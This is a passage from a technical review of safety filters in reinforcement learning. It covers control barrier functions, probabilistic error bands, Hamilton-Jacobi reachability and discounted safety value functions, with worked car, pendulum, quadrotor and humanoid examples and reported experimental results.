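Cheng and colleagues assume a valid h and acknowledge that computing one is hard, as their own pendulum task shows. Even within the range of ±1 radian, the pendulum can be swinging outwards too fast for the motor to stop it in time, because the motor's torque is limited to 15 units. The filtered runs never reached such a state, but the angle limit alone doesn't rule it out. Similarly, if the third car brakes hard and the fifth doesn't, the fourth may be unable to keep both gaps.

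The error band also doesn't justify the safety probability that Cheng and colleagues derive from it. They conclude that if the band holds with probability 1 − δ, the whole set is forward invariant with that probability. But the band holds with this probability at each single state, whereas proving forward invariance requires it to hold at every state along the trajectory. If errors at different states were independent, a 95% band would have a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of holding at 100 states in a row. Errors at neighbouring states are usually similar, so the true figure is likely to be higher, and not every miss causes a violation.

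For 100 states fixed in advance, the designer could allow each a 0.05% chance of error, which widens the band from 2 to about 3.5 standard deviations. But the states an agent visits depend on the unknown dynamics, so they are not fixed in advance. The guarantee therefore needs a band that holds at all states at once, like the one Vignola and colleagues use.

The pendulum model also has an error that d(s) cannot represent. The motor's torque is multiplied by 3/(ml²) to give its effect on the angular acceleration. This coefficient is 3 for the true mass and length of 1, but about 1.09 in the nominal model, where both are 1.4. A torque of 10 therefore adds 30 to the angular acceleration instead of the predicted 10.9. The difference of 19.1 changes sign with the torque, while d(s) has only one value at each state. A stronger inward push from the filter is usually harmless, but an outward torque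 that the filter approves also has almost three times the predicted effect. Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier work, including that of Cheng and colleagues, for assuming that the action term is fully known, because this assumption can invalidate the safety guarantee.

### Effects on learning

An agent trained with a filter can keep proposing unsafe actions. At 1 m from an obstacle, for example, the filter reduces a proposed speed of 3 m/s to 1.5 m/s and leaves a proposed 1.5 m/s unchanged. Both proposals earn the same reward, so training doesn't discourage the unsafe one. If the designer later removes the filter, an agent that still proposes 3 m/s there will crash.

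In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured this in a simulated navigation task with obstacles, where the action is the agent's velocity. Besides filtering during training, they tried a penalty that grows with the size of the filter's correction and with the violation of the barrier condition. They tested the agents in 1,000 random environments and counted a run as a success if the agent reached the goal without a collision.

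| Training | Success with filter in use | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the agent trained with the filter alone did worse than an agent that had never had one. Adding the penalty mostly fixed this. The penalty alone did almost as well as the combination, so the filter's main benefit was preventing collisions during training. When Yang and colleagues added noise to the dynamics, the gap widened, with the combination at 91.7% and the penalty alone at 87.6%.

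They then used both to train a humanoid robot in simulation and ran it without a filter on real stairs and around obstacles. It climbed steps 0.3 m high, on which a policy trained without the barrier stumbled. They dropped the filter because noisy sensors and limited onboard computing make it hard to run. Without it, nothing checks the robot's actions against the barrier condition, so the robot is no longer guaranteed to satisfy its constraints.

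The penalty and the guiding design of Cheng and colleagues both teach the agent to propose actions that need less correction. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues) proves that neither is necessary if the filter is perfect and stays in place after training. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action would take the system out of the largest safe set. Such a filter doesn't reduce achievable performance, as Hsu and colleagues also found. The paper adds that a learning algorithm that converges without a filter also converges with one. It recommends training and deploying with the same filter, the most permissive one available.

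A barrier filter is usually stricter than that. If the model is exact, a robot 1 m from the wall could drive at 3 m/s for one step and still stop with 0.7 m to spare, but with η = 0.2 the filter limits it to 2 m/s. The theorem doesn't cover such a filter, which can reduce the agent's reward.

Oh and colleagues' experiments used filters based on reachability instead of barrier functions. They trained a simulated car on two tasks, driving to a goal past pillars and circling inside a walled square. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car could come to a safe stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task. A second filter used a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered methods. The filtered agents earned at least as much reward as the others. In the circling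 task, the first filter also sped up learning, probably because it prevented many useless attempts that would have ended at the wall.

### Learning the model or the barrier

The method of Cheng and colleagues requires a control-affine nominal model with a correct action term, an error band that is reliable along the whole trajectory, and a barrier that is valid within the actuator limits. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 learn one or more of these from data.

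Zhou and colleagues learn the error in both the action term and the term that depends only on the state. They set the safety margin from the model's recent prediction errors, using a statistical technique called adaptive conformal prediction. In 100 simulated runs per system, their method kept a cart-pole safe in 100% of runs and a quadrotor safe in 98%. Without the margin, the figures were 19% and 0%. Their theorem covers only a single step and allows a 2% probability of failure, so the results for whole runs are better than it guarantees.

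*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) keeps Cheng and colleagues' guiding design and slack variable but replaces the nominal model with a group of neural networks, trained on a million recorded transitions before the agent starts learning. On three simulated robots with speed limits, the method had fewer violations than three methods that limit expected cost, but it did not eliminate them. The safety margin averages the networks' individual noise estimates and ignores how much their predictions disagree, so it may not grow in regions with little data, where a wide margin matters most. Someone also has to collect the million transitions safely.

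A filter can also work without a model at run time. In *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) learn a function of state and action, and the filter uses its sign to decide whether an action is safe. They have no formal guarantee when they learn this function by reinforcement learning alone. They can prove safety if they start from a known barrier or from an expert controller that is already safe, and if the learning error stays below a bound ε everywhere. The designer then has to tighten the constraint, by 2(1 − η)ε/η for a known barrier that may lose up to a fraction η of its value per step. For ε = 0.01 m, this is 0.08 m when η = 0.2 but almost 2 m when η = 0.01.

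Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, learn a barrier for random dynamics without a nominal model. Their function B is low at the start and high at unsafe states. If B starts at no more than b₀, is at least ν at every unsafe state, and rises by at most c per step on average, then

P(unsafe within T steps) ≤ (b₀ + cT)/ν.

This bound covers a whole run but weakens as the run gets longer. With b₀ = 0.01, c = 0.001 and ν = 1, it is 11% for 100 steps and exceeds 100% for 1,000. On seven simulated tasks, Majumdar and colleagues report guaranteed safety probabilities between 0.57 and 0.97. These may be too high, because their published formula for c takes a minimum over states, whereas the theorem needs a c that holds at every state. The learned policies had no violations in tests on five of the seven tasks. Training was much less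 safe, with violations ranging from 24 for an inverted pendulum to 105,113 for a four-legged robot.

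## Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and the largest safe set

A barrier filter works only if the designer has already found a valid barrier. The car's barrier, h = p − v²/8, came from its stopping distance, but few systems have such a simple formula. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead computes the barrier from the dynamics, the constraint set and a bound on the disturbances. It finds the largest set in which a controller can keep the system.

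### Safety as a game

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability models safety as a game. The controller chooses actions to keep the system in the constraint set, and an imaginary opponent chooses the disturbance, within the assumed bound, to push it out. A controller that withstands the worst disturbance also withstands any other within the bound, including non-adversarial ones such as wind or brake wear.

Let l(x) be a margin that is non-negative inside the constraint set and negative outside, such as the distance to a wall. The safety value function V is the smallest future margin when the controller acts as well as possible against the worst allowed disturbance:

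V(x) = max_u min_d [ min_{t ≥ 0} l(x(t)) ].

Here u and d stand for whole strategies. If V(x) ≥ 0, the controller can keep the margin non-negative forever, whatever the disturbance does. Otherwise, some allowed disturbance forces a violation. The states with V ≥ 0 therefore form the largest safe set.

Suppose a disturbance can take away up to 1 m/s² of the car's 4 m/s² of braking. The controller's best choice is to brake fully, and the opponent's is to take away the full 1 m/s², so the car needs v²/6 metres to stop and

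V = p − v²/6.

As on the wet road, the car needs 10.67 m to stop from 8 m/s. Ten metres from the wall, V is therefore −0.67 instead of 2, and the state is no longer safe. In the worst case the car hits the wall at 2 m/s.

### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs inequality

When no formula for V exists, a computer can find V by solving the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality. For a game that ends at time T, it reads

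min { l(x) − V(x,t), ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∂V/∂x · f(x,u,d) } = 0, with V(x,T) = l(x),

where f gives the rate of change of the state. Neither term in the braces can be negative, and at every state at least one is zero. If the first is zero, the smallest margin is the present one. Otherwise the smallest margin is still to come, and V stays constant under best play until the system gets there. As T grows, V inside the safe set stops depending on t, and the time derivative drops out.

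The car's V passes this test. The distance changes at rate −v and the speed at rate d − b, where b is the braking and d the disturbance, so V changes at rate −v + (v/3)(b − d). With b = 4 and d = 1, this is −v + v = 0. The first term, l − V = v²/6, is never negative.

A solver divides the state space into a grid, sets V = l at the final time and works backwards until V stops changing. Computing time and memory grow exponentially with the number of state variables. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit at about five variables.

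### A supervisor for any learning algorithm

Researchers cite two different works as "Fisac et al. 2019". The first, *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, preprint 2017), uses V to switch between the learning algorithm and a supervisor. While V(x) > 0, the learning algorithm may take any action. Otherwise the supervisor applies the safest action, the one that maximises the worst-case rate of change of V. For the car, this is full braking. Projecting onto the nearest allowed action would also keep the system safe if the model were right, but the safest action raises V the most, which provides some protection if the model is wrong.

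A wide disturbance bound restricts what the agent can try while learning, and the actual disturbance may exceed a narrow one, so Fisac and colleagues estimate the bound from data. They compare measured accelerations with the model's predictions, fit a Gaussian process to the differences and use its 95% band at each state as the new bound. They then solve for V again with this bound.

Like the band in Cheng and colleagues' barrier filter, this one is reliable at any single state, but not necessarily at all states at once. But the bound doesn't have to hold everywhere. Suppose the car's brakes lose at most 1 m/s² of deceleration at every state where V = 1, but may lose more at states with a lower V. A car that starts with V ≥ 1 can always stop at least 1 m short of the wall. To get closer, it would have to pass through a state with V = 1, where full braking keeps V from falling. Fisac and colleagues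 prove the same result for every non-negative level of V.

Their global test builds on this result. Using all the data so far, it estimates the probability that the bound holds throughout at least one level between 0 and the current V. If the probability drops below a threshold, the supervisor takes over, even when the state is well inside the safe set. The estimate is computationally demanding because the numerical methods they cite can handle only about 25 points of the state space at once.

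The local test takes less computation because it checks only how likely the bound is to hold at the current state. It triggers the safest action when that probability is too low. This guarantees only that the action keeps V from falling at that moment, with at least the computed probability. The system could still drift into a region where the model is wrong.

### The quadrotor flights

Fisac and colleagues tested the framework on real quadrotors that had to follow a changing target altitude without touching the floor or a 2.8 m ceiling. The safety analysis used only two state variables, altitude and vertical speed.

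In the first flight, the supervisor assumed a fixed bound of 1.5 m/s² on unmodelled accelerations in either direction. The learning controller started in mid-air with all its parameters at zero, so the quadrotor immediately fell. At the edge of the safe set, the supervisor commanded full thrust, and the vehicle came to a hover just above the floor. After about 40 seconds the learner managed to climb towards its target, and after 60 seconds it roughly followed the target path, which alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The vehicle never crashed, but the interventions slowed learning because the learner could infer little about the effects of its own commands from data recorded while the supervisor was flying.

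In the second flight, the system started with the same bound but updated it in the air. After 10 seconds of data, it fitted its first Gaussian process and computed a new safe set in about 2 seconds. This set was too large. The quadrotor soon measured disturbances near the edge of the new band, and the local test kept it away from the floor. With 20 seconds of data, the system computed a third set, between the first two in size, and the learner resumed its task without further interventions from the local test.

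The third experiment used a lighter quadrotor, a disturbance bound of ±2 m/s² and a fan on the floor that was switched on after about 45 seconds. Without the local test, the vehicle repeatedly struck the ground. With the test, it detected the mismatch and stayed out of the airflow for the rest of the flight. The original guarantee failed because its bound did not cover the disturbance from the fan. The local test prevented crashes in this experiment, although its own guarantee is too weak to ensure that it would.

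### Learning the value function from samples

The second work, *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019), replaces the grid with reinforcement learning. In discrete time and without a disturbance, V satisfies

V(s) = min { l(s), max_a V(s′) },

where s′ is the next state. The smallest margin is either the present one or the smallest that follows the best action.

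Reinforcement learning usually solves such equations by inserting the current estimate on the right and taking the result as the new estimate. Here this can get stuck, because the equation has wrong solutions. If l is never below −1, for example, V = −5 everywhere satisfies it, and a learner that starts with this estimate never improves it. Fisac and colleagues therefore add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

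V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min { l(s), max_a V(s′) }.

One can read 1 − γ as the probability that the episode ends now, so that only the present margin counts.

Suppose two estimates of V differ by at most e at any state. Taking a minimum or maximum can't increase this difference, and the factor γ shrinks it, so after one update the estimates differ by at most γe. At γ = 0.9, less than 1% of the original difference remains after 50 updates. All starting estimates therefore converge to the same solution. This proof covers exact updates of a table with one entry per state and doesn't extend to neural networks.

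Fisac and colleagues compared the results of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, with analytic and numerical solutions. They then learned safe sets and control policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions, far more than a standard grid solver can handle.

The update needs only the margin function and samples of states, actions and next states, not a model. But the learner must discover which states lead to failure, and it offers no guarantees while it is learning. If the estimates in a table start at zero or above, the learner can't mark any state as unsafe until its data include a violation. Like other learned safety critics, it is therefore best trained in a simulator.

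### Distant failures that look safe

Discounting also changes the answer. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure k steps ahead, and −1 ever after. The true value is −1 all along. With discounting, the value at the failure is still −1, and each step before it gives

V_k = (1 − γ) + γV_{k−1}, so V_k = 1 − 2γᵏ.

At γ = 0.9 this is −0.06 for a failure 6 steps away but +0.04 for one 7 steps away. The learner labels the second state safe, although no action can prevent the failure. A supervisor that waits for V to reach zero would take over too late.

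The error can only add unsafe states to the safe set, never remove safe ones, because V is never larger than the present margin l and mixing in some of l can only raise it. Assigning a larger negative margin to failure only makes the error start further from failure. With −9 instead of −1, the value is 1 − 10γᵏ, and at γ = 0.9 the error starts 22 steps from failure.

A higher γ helps more, but it makes the updates converge more slowly. In the original example, the mistake begins at 69 steps when γ is 0.99 and at about 6,900 when it is 0.9999. Hsu and colleagues found that training became extremely slow when they started at 0.99, so in several experiments they started lower and gradually raised γ towards 1.

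They also changed the problem so that the error falls on the cautious side. In a reach-avoid problem, the system has to reach a target without failing on the way. Let r(s) be positive inside the target and negative outside. With the signs used here, their equation is

V(s) = (1 − γ) min { r(s), l(s) } + γ min { l(s), max { r(s), max_a V(s′) } }.

An episode that ends early now counts as a success only if the system is already in the target. If r is −1 until the system reaches the target k steps ahead and 1 from then on, and l stays at 1, the value is 2γᵏ − 1. At γ = 0.9, this is negative for a target 7 steps away, so the target looks unreachable. However, the exact solution never labels a state as a success if failure is unavoidable from it. As γ approaches 1, the computed set grows towards the true one. For lasting safety, the target must be a place where the system can remain safe, such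 as a parking space for the car.

Neural networks reintroduce the dangerous errors. Hsu and colleagues measured a false-success rate, which counts states where the network predicts success but its policy fails. It was 6.6% and 7.9% for two versions of a simple simulated car, 20% for a lunar lander and 23.3% for a pursuit game between two cars. They therefore don't trust the network's prediction until they have simulated its policy from the state in question. With an accurate simulator, this check reduces false successes for the simple car to zero, but it requires a model again.

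### Discounting without moving the boundary

Other researchers have looked for updates that converge without moving the boundary of the safe set. Li, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Infinite Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed one for reach-avoid games against a disturbance and proved that it can be adapted to compute the safe set. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, multiply each future margin by a discount that shrinks with time. For avoiding failure, a one-step version of their update is

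V(s) = min { l(s), γ max_a V(s′) }.

Multiplying a margin by a positive number can't change its sign. In the earlier example, a failure k steps ahead now has the value −γᵏ, which is negative for every k. For k = 7 and γ = 0.9, the value is −0.48, so the learner correctly labels the state unsafe.

This precision is hard to preserve in a neural network. A safe state's discounted margins shrink towards zero over an infinite horizon, so its value is exactly zero. A state 50 steps from failure has a value of −0.005, and a small approximation error is enough to confuse the two. El-Hajj and colleagues tested the method on two systems with known dynamics, one with two state variables and one with three. For the second, a car, the learned boundary closely matched a numerical solution. They leave open whether training with a neural network always converges.

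### Humanoids and other large systems

The largest of these systems is a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) learn the safety value of a walking policy they had already trained. They argue that the 2019 update learns too slowly because it passes information about a failure back only one step at a time. Their method looks ahead a random number of steps, 100 on average in their main setting, and combines the smallest margin along the way with the current estimate of the safety value at the last step.

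They measured how often each method labelled a state as safe when a violation in fact followed:

| Test | One-step discounted update | λ-Reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 49.3% | 0.2% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 59.7% | 6.5% |
| Simulation, moving obstacles | 60.5% | 6.1% |
| Real robot, pushed | 45.2% | 20.3% |
| Real robot, balls thrown at it | 72.2% | 30.5% |

Discounting explains little of this gap. When Chen and colleagues limited their method to one step, which nearly removes the discount, it had about the same error rates in simulation as the older update. The slow spread of information appears to be the main cause. On the real robot, λ-Reachability still missed between a fifth and a third of the dangerous states. It also provides no safety guarantee and doesn't choose actions, so for now it can serve only as a warning system.

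*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns safety and reward together in a single value function, with an adversarial disturbance. The method keeps the discounting from 2019, so its safe set is exact only as γ approaches 1. The convergence proof covers finite tables of states and actions. With neural networks, the trained policies had almost no violations in simulated control tasks, but the method doesn't guarantee safety during training.

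A formal safety guarantee is possible for medium-sized systems if the designer knows the dynamics. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, start from a small set around an equilibrium in which a simple controller provably keeps the system safe. They then train a backup policy to return to this set quickly from as many states as possible. At run time, a filter simulates the backup policy and allows only actions after which the system can still return safely to the set. Because the filter checks the backup policy at every step, poor training makes the filter more restrictive but not unsafe.

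For a vehicle with three state variables, a grid solver could still compute the largest safe set. Yun and colleagues' learned set covered 98.2% of that set on the slice they compared. They also tested a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, which had to follow a loop that rises above a 3 m ceiling. The quadrotor stayed below the ceiling in all 10,000 test episodes. A barrier-function method also had no violations, but its typical position error was 3.71 m, compared with 0.59 m for the new method. The guarantee also covers task training, because the filter is active from the start. But it assumes exact dynamics and no disturbance, so it would not cover a gust like the one from the fan.
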